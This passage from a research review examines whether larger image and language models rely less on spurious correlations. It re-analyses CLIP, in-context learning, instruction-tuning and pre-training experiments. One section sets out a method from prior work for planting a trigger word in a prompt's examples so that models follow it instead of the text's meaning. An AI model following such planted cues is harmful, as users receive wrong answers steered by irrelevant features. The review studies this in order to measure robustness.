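Sarridis and colleagues also compared pre-training datasets within seven groups of models that share a family, image resolution and patch size. They report that models pre-trained on larger and curated datasets tended to do better, but they show the results only in a plot and give no average difference. The comparison therefore supports a general tendency but doesn't establish a gain of 25 points.

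Curation may also help on one benchmark and not another. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B, two datasets from the same project, both average 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the score is 81.1% with the filtered data and 52.7% with the unfiltered data. The ImageNet averages are 77.3% with the filtered data and 54.0% without filtering, so models trained on the filtered data may do better on CelebA because they recognise images better in general.

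### Patches and resolution

Larger encoders often come with smaller patches, which give a model a more detailed view of the image. A 224-pixel image has $(224/16)^2 = 196$ 16-pixel patches but 49 32-pixel patches. In seven matched comparisons, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average and raised it on CelebA by 1.6. In 25 comparisons, higher resolution added 3.4 points on UrbanCars and made almost no difference on CelebA.

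These average effects are about as large as the apparent effect of encoder size on UrbanCars. A study that compares a base model with 32-pixel patches to a large model with 14-pixel patches may therefore attribute to size a benefit that comes from finer detail.

### Studies that favour larger CLIP models

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found in *From What to How* that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling genuine images of a class from misleading ones. They tested the encoders B/32, B/16, L/14 and H/14, which are named by model size and patch size. They measured performance by AUC, as Neuhaus and colleagues had, and included 50 of the shortcuts from that earlier work.

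The result is weak evidence about size, because other factors changed too. B/32 and B/16 are both base-size encoders but differ in patch size. B/16 and L/14 had the same training data, but H/14 was trained on DFN-5B, another curated dataset. Only the step from B/16 to L/14 changes encoder size while keeping the data fixed, and it also reduces the patch size slightly.

Dreyer and colleagues also found their new test cases by looking for images that misled B/16. A model tends to do badly on a test built from its own mistakes, so L/14 had an advantage over B/16. Only 57 of 232 failures involved spurious correlations in the usual sense. Of the rest, 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, 78 involved compound nouns and 21 involved writing in the image.

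Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that tests built around the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers can make CLIP models look more robust than they are. Their test, CounterAnimal, sorts photographs of each animal by background and keeps a pair of backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differs greatly. Other CLIP models also did worse on the harder backgrounds, while ImageNet classifiers had much less trouble with them. Larger networks and higher-quality pre-training data both helped.

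The benefit of size on CounterAnimal may be consistent with the UrbanCars results. CounterAnimal varies only the background, and on UrbanCars images where only the background conflicts with the label, parameter count still correlated with accuracy (0.49). Size may help with some single shortcuts but not when several conflict with the label at once. However, the models behind the 0.49 correlation were not matched on pre-training data, so better data could also explain it.

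### Amount of data or kind of data

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang et al., 2022) tested five possible reasons why CLIP models cope better than earlier classifiers with natural changes in test images, such as a new source of photographs: the size of the training set, its composition, the use of text during training, the use of text at test time, and CLIP's training objective. A more diverse training set explained most of the gain, and the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

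The experiments did not focus on shortcuts, and model size was not among the five causes. Still, the experiments suggest another explanation for the correlation that Sarridis and colleagues found between data size and worst-group accuracy. Larger web datasets usually contain more varied scenes, so a model may do better because it has seen pickups in city streets and blond men, not because it has seen more images. The ImageNet-21k results fit this explanation, since that dataset adds new categories as well as new images.

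### An experiment that could separate the factors

A factorial experiment would train a model for every combination of the factors in question. Let $A(s, d)$ be the worst-group accuracy of a model of size $s$ pre-trained on dataset $d$. The effect of size with dataset $d$ is

$$\Delta(d) = A(\text{large}, d) - A(\text{small}, d),$$

and the interaction between size and data is $\Delta(d_2) - \Delta(d_1)$. If it is positive, a large model gains more than a small one from switching to dataset $d_2$.

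The Waterbirds results of Ghosal and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much the effect of size depends on the pre-training data. For the tiny and base transformers, the effect of size is 2.8 points with ImageNet-1k and 17.6 points with ImageNet-21k, an interaction of 14.8 points. For the smallest and largest BiT models, the interaction is 5.4 − (−3.2) = 8.6 points. An interaction of this size would mean that the advantage of large models cannot be split into one fixed share for size and another for data.

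A fuller experiment could cross three encoder sizes with two amounts of data and two levels of curation, which makes 12 combinations. All models would need the same architecture family, patch size, image resolution and test prompts, with the learning rate tuned separately for each size. The experiment would also have to fix either the total number of images each model sees or the number of passes through the dataset. A model that sees 12.8 billion images in total goes through a dataset of 400 million images 32 times but one of 2 billion only 6.4 times. Giving every model the same number of passes would mean longer training on the larger dataset.

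Each combination would also need several training runs. Suppose runs of the same model vary with a standard deviation of 5 points on the worst group. The difference between two single models then has a standard error of about 7 points, too large to detect a loss of 4.2 points. Three runs per combination, or 36 in total, would give each encoder size 12 runs. The standard error of the difference between two sizes would then fall to about 2 points. Interactions would need more runs, because each one compares smaller groups of models.

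The DataComp project, which produced DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, already provides filtered and unfiltered data at four sizes, so the main cost would be training. Researchers could also test each model both zero-shot and after retraining a last layer on balanced groups. If a large model did badly only in the zero-shot test, the problem would probably be how it matches images to the class descriptions rather than its image features. To test the role of variety, they could keep the number of images fixed and change only the share that contradicts a shortcut, for example by adding or removing photographs of pickups in cities.

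## Are larger language models more easily misled by shortcuts in a prompt?

In some tests, larger language models follow a shortcut in a prompt more often than smaller ones, but the trend is uneven and reverses on other tasks. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, which hurts when the examples support a shortcut and helps when they rule it out.

### Planting a shortcut in a prompt

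In the experiments so far, models picked up shortcuts during training, but a language model can also pick one up from its prompt. In-context learning uses a prompt that contains a few solved examples, such as four film reviews each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review. The model continues the text with a label. Its parameters stay the same, so a shortcut learned this way does not carry over to other prompts.

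Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether models pick up such shortcuts. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a trigger that has nothing to do with the task, such as the word "water" or the sentence "This is a shortcut."
2. Choose a target label, such as "positive", and add the trigger to the prompt's examples with that label.
3. Add the same trigger to test items with the other label.

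The sentiment (the core feature) and the trigger (the spurious feature) now each predict the label of every example in the prompt. The altered test items form an anti-shortcut test set.

The main experiments used four examples per prompt, with the trigger at the end of each text. They covered two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, a family of openly released language models. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and OLID contains social media posts labelled as offensive or not. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy without a trigger, followed in brackets by the percentage points lost with the word trigger and with the sentence trigger.

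| Model | SST-2 | MR | CR | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2 (0.2, 4.1) | 50.8 (0.9, 8.2) | 52.4 (2.0, 42.5) | – |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3 (51.1, 48.1) | 63.5 (41.5, 52.7) | 60.0 (8.6, 49.7) | – |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 (5.8, 21.8) | 83.2 (16.2, 17.5) | 90.1 (7.8, 49.8) | 73.2 (5.4, 29.2) |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 (0.8, 27.4) | 80.5 (13.7, 17.4) | 89.3 (3.8, 58.6) | 75.1 (3.5, 20.2) |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 (8.5, 23.6) | 87.5 (12.5, 20.1) | 89.0 (5.4, 49.2) | 77.1 (11.2, 25.1) |
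| OPT-13B | 96.0 (20.6, 33.7) | 91.6 (15.6, 31.2) | 92.3 (24.4, 34.6) | 80.1 (15.2, 32.2) |

Adding the trigger only to the prompt changed accuracy by less than 5 points in almost every case, and adding it only to the test items changed accuracy by less than 4. The large losses appeared only when the trigger was in both places, so the models must have learned the link between trigger and label from the examples.

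A single example can be enough to create that link. In a test with eight examples, putting the trigger in one example did more damage than putting it in four.

### Testing the claim of inverse scaling

Tang and colleagues describe their result as inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as models grow. They cite the two GPT-2 models, where the word trigger lowered performance by an average of 1.04 points in the smaller model and 33.71 points in the larger one.

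This comparison is weak evidence about size because GPT-2 base could not do the task even without a trigger. Its accuracy was 50–52%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy could still drop, since a model that always follows the trigger scores zero on the anti-shortcut set, and the sentence trigger lowered it from 52.4% to 9.9% on CR. But a model that cannot judge sentiment was not using the core feature to begin with, so its results cannot show whether larger models are more likely to stop using that feature when a trigger is present.

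The OPT models are a better test because all four could do the tasks. The table below averages their losses over the four datasets.

| Model | Word trigger (points lost) | Sentence trigger (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Nearly all of the increase occurs between OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B. With the sentence trigger, the largest model lost only 3.3 points more than the smallest. On CR, the largest model lost the least with this trigger, 34.6 points compared with 49.8 for OPT-1.3B. None of the eight combinations of dataset and trigger shows a loss that grows with every increase in model size.

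A bigger loss can also reflect a higher starting point. With the sentence trigger on OLID, OPT-13B lost about 3 points more than OPT-1.3B but still ended 4 points ahead. On the anti-shortcut set, OPT-13B was less accurate than OPT-1.3B in five of the eight combinations and more accurate in the other three.

The number of examples in the prompt may have exaggerated the difference between larger and smaller models. When Tang and colleagues varied this number on SST-2, the performance of the three smaller OPT models dropped most with two examples, while that of OPT-13B dropped most with four. The main experiments used four, which is the worst case only for OPT-13B.

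The trend reversed for the OPT models when they had to extract information from text. One task was to find the name of a film's director. The prompt's examples had triggers on both sides of the director's name, while the test items had them around an actor's name. With the word trigger, OPT-1.3B's performance fell by 15.60 points and OPT-13B's by only 6.60. Across two extraction datasets with two triggers each, OPT-13B's performance fell less than OPT-1.3B's in all four cases. Tang and colleagues also claim inverse scaling for extraction, but only the GPT-2 results support this.

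### Flipped and meaningless labels

In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest that larger models may follow a trigger more because they are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, including shortcuts.

The main evidence for this ability comes from experiments with flipped labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with 16 examples per class and swapped the labels on a growing share of them. When every label was swapped, positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". The researchers still scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50%. A model with 80% accuracy on normal prompts would score 20% if it reversed all its answers.

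Small models' accuracy barely changed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Accuracy among Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The three PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and were trained on the same data, which makes them a matched comparison.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. Larger models lost less accuracy from this change. On one task, deciding whether one text entails another, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B scored near chance, while PaLM-540B did much better.

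Factors other than size also mattered. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance accuracy when the labels were flipped, so Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, did not fall below chance at any size. It learned meaningless labels better than PaLM did, but it followed flipped labels less.

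### When learning from the prompt helps

A simple formula can show why the same ability helps in one prompt and harms in another. Let $a$ be how strongly a model's own reading of a text favours the usual label, $t$ how strongly the prompt's examples favour the other label, and $\beta$ how much the model learns from examples. The model gives the usual label when

$$s = a - \beta t$$

is positive. Suppose a small model has $a = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and a large model has $a = 3$ and $\beta = 2$. These values are invented.

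| Prompt | $t$ | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only on examples of the wrong label | 2 | $s = 1$, right | $s = -1$, wrong |
| Trigger equally often on both labels | 0 | $s = 2$, right | $s = 3$, right |
| All labels deliberately flipped | 2 | $s = 1$, ignores the new labels | $s = -1$, follows the new labels |

The large model does what the user wants in the last case and fails in the first for the same reason. In the second case, the examples show that the trigger doesn't predict the label, so learning from them does no harm. Such examples work like the counterexamples in training data that Tu and colleagues studied, except that the model uses them without being trained on them.

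Size can also increase $a$, because larger models understand text better. If the large model had $a = 5$, it would resist the trigger. The effect of size therefore depends on which of the two grows faster. This may be one reason the OPT results are uneven.

A model can also be easy to mislead because its understanding is poor. The word trigger reduced GPT-2 large's accuracy on SST-2 from 63.3% to 12.2%. The low accuracy without the trigger suggests a small $a$, so even a weak link to the trigger could decide the answer. GPT-2 large has less than 1% as many parameters as the GPT-3 model that failed to follow flipped labels, so a model does not need the ability to relearn labels to follow a trigger. None of these studies directly tested whether that ability explains OPT-13B's larger losses.

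### Ambiguous examples

When two features fit a prompt's examples equally well, which one a model uses depends on its existing biases. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) examined these biases in two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

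Each prompt had 16 examples. In one prompt, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. A positive restaurant review would be labelled 1 by sentiment but 0 by topic, so the models' answers to such reviews show which rule they follow.

Davinci and text-davinci-002 both followed sentiment far more often than features such as review length or the presence of the word "food". They differed when a task involved two texts. On MultiNLI, where the label could stand for entailment or for word overlap, davinci followed word overlap on 69.5% of the items where the two conflicted, and text-davinci-002 on 39.2%. Si and colleagues name pre-training data and instruction training as the main differences between the models. They did not compare sizes, partly because smaller models often did no better than chance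 on such tasks.

They then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature, such as topic or length. The figures below are the average percentage of conflicting items on which each model followed that feature.

| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Half of the examples replaced with ones that rule out the usual feature | 65.5 | 51.6 |
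| Instruction naming the intended feature | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Explanation after each example | 61.2 | 64.3 |

Even with eight examples that ruled out the usual feature, text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature only about half the time. The term $t$ in the formula therefore has to outweigh existing preferences, and users may do better by explaining the task than by adding counterexamples alone.

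### Shortcuts in the test sentences

A model may also have learned a shortcut during training, so the prompt doesn't have to teach it one. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested language models on HANS and on MultiNLI pairs altered with misleading negations, irrelevant phrases or Bible-style wording. They report that larger models rely more on shortcuts, whether or not the prompt includes examples.

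Their evidence about size comes mainly from three versions of LLaMA2-Chat. The table gives the models' accuracy on the HANS pairs that break each rule. The prompts with examples contained three random MultiNLI pairs, and in the last three rows each pair also had a written analysis.

| Prompt | HANS rule | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | word overlap | 40.0 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| No examples | runs of words | 46.4 | 6.0 | 53.8 |
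| No examples | grammatical units | 25.4 | 0.8 | 34.9 |
| Three examples | word overlap | 75.3 | 48.5 | 3.6 |
| Three examples | runs of words | 59.5 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Three examples | grammatical units | 33.1 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| Three examples with analysis | word overlap | 34.9 | 51.1 | 66.2 |
| Three examples with analysis | runs of words | 37.7 | 37.2 | 54.0 |
| Three examples with analysis | grammatical units | 42.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |

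Only the prompts with plain examples support the claim. Without examples, the 70B model did slightly better than the 7B model on all three rules, and the 13B model was the exception. With written analyses, the 70B model did best on two of the three.

Nevertheless, the 70B model given plain examples answered "entailment" to almost every HANS pair, including more than 99% of the rule-fitting pairs, for which that answer is correct. It did not do the same on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, where it scored 57.8% and always answering "entailment" would score about 33%. Something about the HANS pairs, probably the words shared by the two sentences, must have prompted the answer.

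Other models in the study did much better. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, got 92.0% of the rule-breaking pairs right for grammatical units when given plain examples. So not every large model fails the way the 70B model did.

### Newer tests

More recent experiments have focused on misleading labels, mostly in models with at most 12 billion parameters. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with up to eight examples in the prompt. On SST-2, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. Like the largest GPT-3 model, it no longer consistently used the labels' usual meanings, but it did not reverse them.

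Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meanings of labels, citing an override rate of exactly zero. But that rate could only be zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and the two always differ. The accuracies are better evidence, but they don't show what would happen with more examples. On sentiment tasks, the loss in accuracy grew from 5–10 points with one example to more than 40 with eight, whereas Wei and colleagues had used 16 examples per class.

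Small models can learn flipped labels on some tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that, on tasks that depend on understanding the text in the prompt, even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters improved as they saw more flipped examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. A sharp size threshold for this ability therefore seems unlikely.

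*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested a simpler shortcut, in which all eight examples had the same label and the correct answer to the test item was the other label. A typical test item described an animal, and the model had to answer "dog" after eight examples labelled "cat".

| Model | Accuracy with balanced labels | Accuracy with one label throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53% | 0% |
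| Qwen3.5-4B | 70% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 12% |
| Pythia-1B | 56% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 0% |

Liu reports a stronger effect in larger models because Qwen3-8B has the largest gap between the two columns. However, its accuracy could not fall lower than that of the smallest models, and its gap is larger only because it did better with balanced labels. In the Llama family, the larger model was slightly more robust. One counterexample also made a large difference, as Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight examples had the label "cat".

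Measurements inside Llama-3.2-1B suggest that the model first computes the right answer and then discards it. Liu could read the correct answer from layers 9 to 11 of the model's 16 almost every time, even when all the examples had the wrong label. By layer 14, this accuracy had fallen to zero. This is consistent with the formula above if the correct answer and the examples are competing influences, with the examples stronger in the later layers.

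All of these models are small compared with the leading systems of 2026, so it is unclear whether those systems would follow a planted trigger more than OPT-13B did in 2023.

### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied tasks on which more reasoning makes answers worse. Reasoning length is separate from model size, because the same model can reason briefly or at length.

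One of their tasks was to predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the grade, while several other details seemed relevant but had little or no connection with it in these data. The researchers tested predictions for 500 students and measured the average size of the errors. To vary the length of reasoning, they either asked for more or less of it, or let the model choose and ranked five answers to each question by length.

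Without examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini made larger errors when asked to reason for longer, while Qwen3-32B made smaller ones and several others showed no clear trend. When the models chose how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse with longer reasoning. Longer reasoning made Opus 4's predictions depend less on study hours and more on sleep and stress.

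Adding 8 or 16 examples of other students and their grades to the prompt reduced every model's errors. With 16 examples, Opus 4's predictions closely followed study hours at every reasoning length. In its written reasoning, the model often compared the new student with the most similar ones in the prompt. The examples were drawn at random from the real data, so they showed which details mattered. Tang and colleagues chose only examples that supported the shortcut, which is why examples could mislead the models in their study and correct them in this one.

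Gema and colleagues also tested their models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning made little difference to accuracy on those tasks. Increasing model size and lengthening reasoning therefore seem to cause different failures, and the fact that a model becomes distracted when it reasons for longer is not evidence that a larger model would be distracted too.

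## Do larger language models discard spurious correlations in their training data?

Larger language models do not reliably discard spurious correlations in their training data. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models of very different sizes learned them, and the larger models did better on some tests and worse on others. These correlations are stored in the model's parameters, so they can affect any request that contains the cue, whereas a shortcut planted in a prompt has no effect once the prompt is gone.

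### How a correlation enters during training

A language model can learn to predict a person's country from their surname if people with that surname mostly come from one country in its pre-training text. Spurious correlations can also arise later, during instruction tuning, when developers train the model on example requests with suitable answers. They combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the model can learn to treat an incidental feature of one dataset's requests as a cue for that dataset's behaviour.

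Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced such a case in Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1. The research institute Ai2 built the family and released all the training data it added. Of about 940,000 instruction-tuning examples, roughly 11,000 teach the model to challenge a user's false assumptions. In about 250 of these, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answer rejects the claim. The trained model also rejected true claims in this format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The core feature is whether the claim is false, and the spurious feature is the format of the question.

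To test the cause, the researchers trained models on different mixes of examples. The model rejected fewer true claims when they either removed false-invention questions or added questions about real inventions with ordinary answers. Changing the data was enough to weaken the shortcut, as with the counterexamples that Tu and colleagues studied.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of why models learn such cues during fine-tuning. A pre-trained model can already do part of the intended task, so the task produces only moderate gradients. A feature that recurs throughout the fine-tuning data but was unrelated to the task in pre-training, such as a persona, is more surprising given the model's pre-training and produces larger gradients. If this is right, being better at the task would not by itself prevent a larger model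 from learning the cue.

### Changing only the irrelevant feature

To measure a learned correlation, researchers can take ordinary requests $x$, change only the spurious feature to get $T(x)$, and compare how often the model shows the behaviour in question:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{behaviour} \mid T(x)) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid x).$$

For example, if a model gives very short answers to 20% of a set of English questions and to 80% of the same questions in Malay, the effect is 60 percentage points.

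Murray and colleagues used this method on a mathematics dataset that makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's instruction data. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of its problems, compared with 0.07% of those in the other mathematics datasets. The dataset's answers often use SymPy, a Python tool for algebra that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their content, the model used SymPy 50% more often. The model made up SymPy's output, which was often wrong, and its accuracy fell.

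Researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which ask for answers such as "YES" or "No". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, but the rewriting hardly affected Qwen2-7B, a control model from another developer. The fall therefore probably comes from Tülu 3's own training data rather than from the rewritten questions being harder.

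### Tülu 3 at three sizes

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three were instruction-tuned on the same data and trained similarly afterwards, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size.

Murray and colleagues tested three correlations at each model size: short answers in Malay and Indonesian, no introduction to code when a request contained "Write a Python function", and a particular solution format when a mathematics problem included a character's backstory. All three models had clearly learned these correlations. The 8B model overfitted to them most consistently, but there was no obvious trend with size.

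Three features are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers used the 8B model as their main testbed, so the choice of features may have favoured correlations that were strong in that model. All three concern the style or format of an answer, and the researchers did not compare model sizes on cues that cause factual errors, such as the rejection of true inventions.

Later training could also hide an effect of size. In the 8B model, training on preferences between answers, followed by reinforcement learning, strengthened some correlations and weakened others, with no clear pattern. A difference between the finished 8B and 405B models might therefore come from these stages.

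### Planted correlations in pre-training

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the strength of a correlation from the start of training. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer city. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the associated attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. If an attribute has $k$ possible values, the surname rule is right for a share of people equal to

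$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

For example, with $\rho = 0.9$ and 50 possible cities, the rule gives the right city for 90.2% of people. The full name is the core feature because it identifies the person, and the surname is the spurious feature.

The models had the GPT-2 design and were trained from scratch. The experiment had three steps:

1. Pre-train each model on biographies of 10,000 of the people, with 50 wordings per person and four passes through the data.
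2. Fine-tune it on questions about 5,000 of these people, mixed with questions about unknown people for which the correct answer is "I don't know".
3. Test it on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones whose names follow the same distribution.

As $\rho$ rose, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown people. Models with 100 million to about 1 billion parameters all showed this decline, and greater size did not reduce it. Wang and colleagues plot the results by size but do not estimate the trend. A lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause, since 10,000 people with six attributes each are only 60,000 facts.

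The surname shortcut explains the fall in refusals, because it supplies an answer for people the model has never seen. At high $\rho$, the models' answers about such people tended to follow the surname rule. But the shortcut alone cannot explain the lower accuracy on known people, because at $\rho = 0.9$ it would give the right answer about 90% of the time. The refusal training may be responsible. When there was no correlation, the models' failures on known people were almost all refusals. A model that relies on surnames has less information to distinguish known people from unknown ones, so training it to refuse questions about unknown people may also make it refuse questions about known people.

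The researchers also proved a related result for kernel regression, which approximates very wide neural networks. In one region of their input space, a strong correlation gives each label, 1 or −1, its usual value with probability 0.99, so the expected label is 0.98 or −0.98. Labels in the other region are random. Under technical conditions, a model that fits every training example and still generalises well gives outputs of about 0.98 in absolute value throughout the first region, even on unseen inputs. A detector that flags outputs below a fixed confidence threshold will miss these guesses. The theorem suggests that making a network wider would not solve this problem, although real language models may not behave like kernel regression.

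### Sentence structure as a shortcut

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on data built so that sentence structure correlated with subject matter. Each of the 21,606 examples paired two related things, such as a place and its country, and each kind of relation had its own grammatical template. The template for countries was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", and the model had to supply Y.

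At test time, the researchers combined each pair with its usual template or with one from another kind of relation. They also tried paraphrases with a different structure. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Usual template | Borrowed template | Paraphrase of usual template | Paraphrase of borrowed template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
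| Base, 1B | 91 | 35 | 47 | 42 |
| Base, 7B | 92 | 47 | 60 | 55 |
| Base, 13B | 94 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| Instruct, 1B | 93 | 42 | 53 | 44 |
| Instruct, 7B | 92 | 51 | 75 | 63 |
| Instruct, 13B | 94 | 40 | 84 | 50 |

Larger models performed much better on paraphrases of the usual template. But on borrowed templates, the 7B models did best and the 13B models did about as badly as the 1B ones. All sizes had the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, so tuning each size separately might change these differences.

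The templates were deliberately vague, which makes the errors hard to interpret. One borrowed sentence states only that a fundamental association links Catalonia with "its corresponding" something. The expected answer was Spain, but a model answered "province", which fits the relation that the template was paired with in training. The wording gave no better clue to the intended relation. The experiment therefore shows that larger models also learn the link between template and relation, but not whether they would ignore it if the sentence specified a country.

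Another test replaced words with their opposites, and the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time with the usual template. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as grammar overriding meaning. But in their altered country template, X is perceived to "lack a superficial detachment" with Y. Lacking detachment is close to being associated, so the original answer is still reasonable.

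The researchers also looked for the effect in existing models. OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of tweets with 85% accuracy when given reworded versions of some templates and 48% when given reworded versions of others. The researchers had sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, so some of this gap would be expected even without a spurious correlation. They found similar gaps in GPT-4o but call that result speculative because they could not confirm that its training data included these templates.

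### Misleading images

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested 15 models that answer questions about images. To build the benchmark, the researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human annotators then selected the errors that seemed to come from a shortcut, such as assuming that a person with ski poles was skiing when they were walking.

For each remaining question, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models was 30 points less accurate on the misleading images. This left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one original image and ten generated ones.

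Three pairs of models allow a rough comparison by size. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 40.7% on the misleading images.

| Model | Original misleading images | Generated misleading images | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
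| GPT-4o-mini | 21.8 | 23.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |

Size did not consistently predict robustness. The larger Llama did worse on both kinds of misleading image, although it did better on the other images. The two Qwen models were almost equal on the generated images. GPT-4o did far better than GPT-4o-mini on the generated images but worse on the original ones. The researchers had chosen the original images because GPT-4o got them wrong. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model.

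With only 124 original images, an accuracy near 35% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences within the Llama and Qwen pairs could be due to chance. The generated images provide more data, but results on them varied between evaluations. Llama-3.2-11B scored 42.6% on these images in the main test and 29.8% in the baseline for a later test of different prompts, a much larger difference than the 4.5-point gap between the two Llama models.

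### Knowing the answer but following the cue

A model can contain the information needed for a correct answer and still follow a spurious cue. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They then asked about 2 + 5 = 7 in many ways, 20 times each. The table shows how often the model wrongly answered "No".

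| Wording | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? Please confirm. | 95% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

The sum is always the same, so an inability to do the arithmetic cannot explain the model's failure. The researchers found no simple rule separating the wordings that fail from those that work. Anthropic has not released the model's training data, so the researchers could not trace the error to particular examples as they did for Tülu 3.

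Factual errors are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues describe a model that was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the term "computer scientist", which appears with ACM much more often than with the Academy in Wikipedia. They consider it highly likely that the training data included the correct fact, but the model may not have learned it. One test would be to repeat the question without the words "computer scientist". If the model then named the Academy, those words probably caused the error. If it still named ACM, it may not have learned the fact, or the error may come from Adve's name, which also appears more often with ACM.

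Warning a model about shortcuts can also help distinguish between the two explanations, because a warning adds no knowledge of the answer. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* asked models to describe possible spurious features, then answer without relying on them. On the original misleading images, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% for GPT-4o, from 35% to 50% for Llama-3.2-11B and from 38% to 52% for Qwen2.5-7B.

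Accuracy on the other images changed by no more than 2 points after the warning, so the models were not avoiding obvious answers everywhere, which would also have raised accuracy on questions selected because the obvious answer is wrong. At least some of the errors therefore seem to come from using the wrong cue. About half of the answers were still wrong after the warning, and in those cases the models may have kept using the shortcut or failed to recognise what is in the image.

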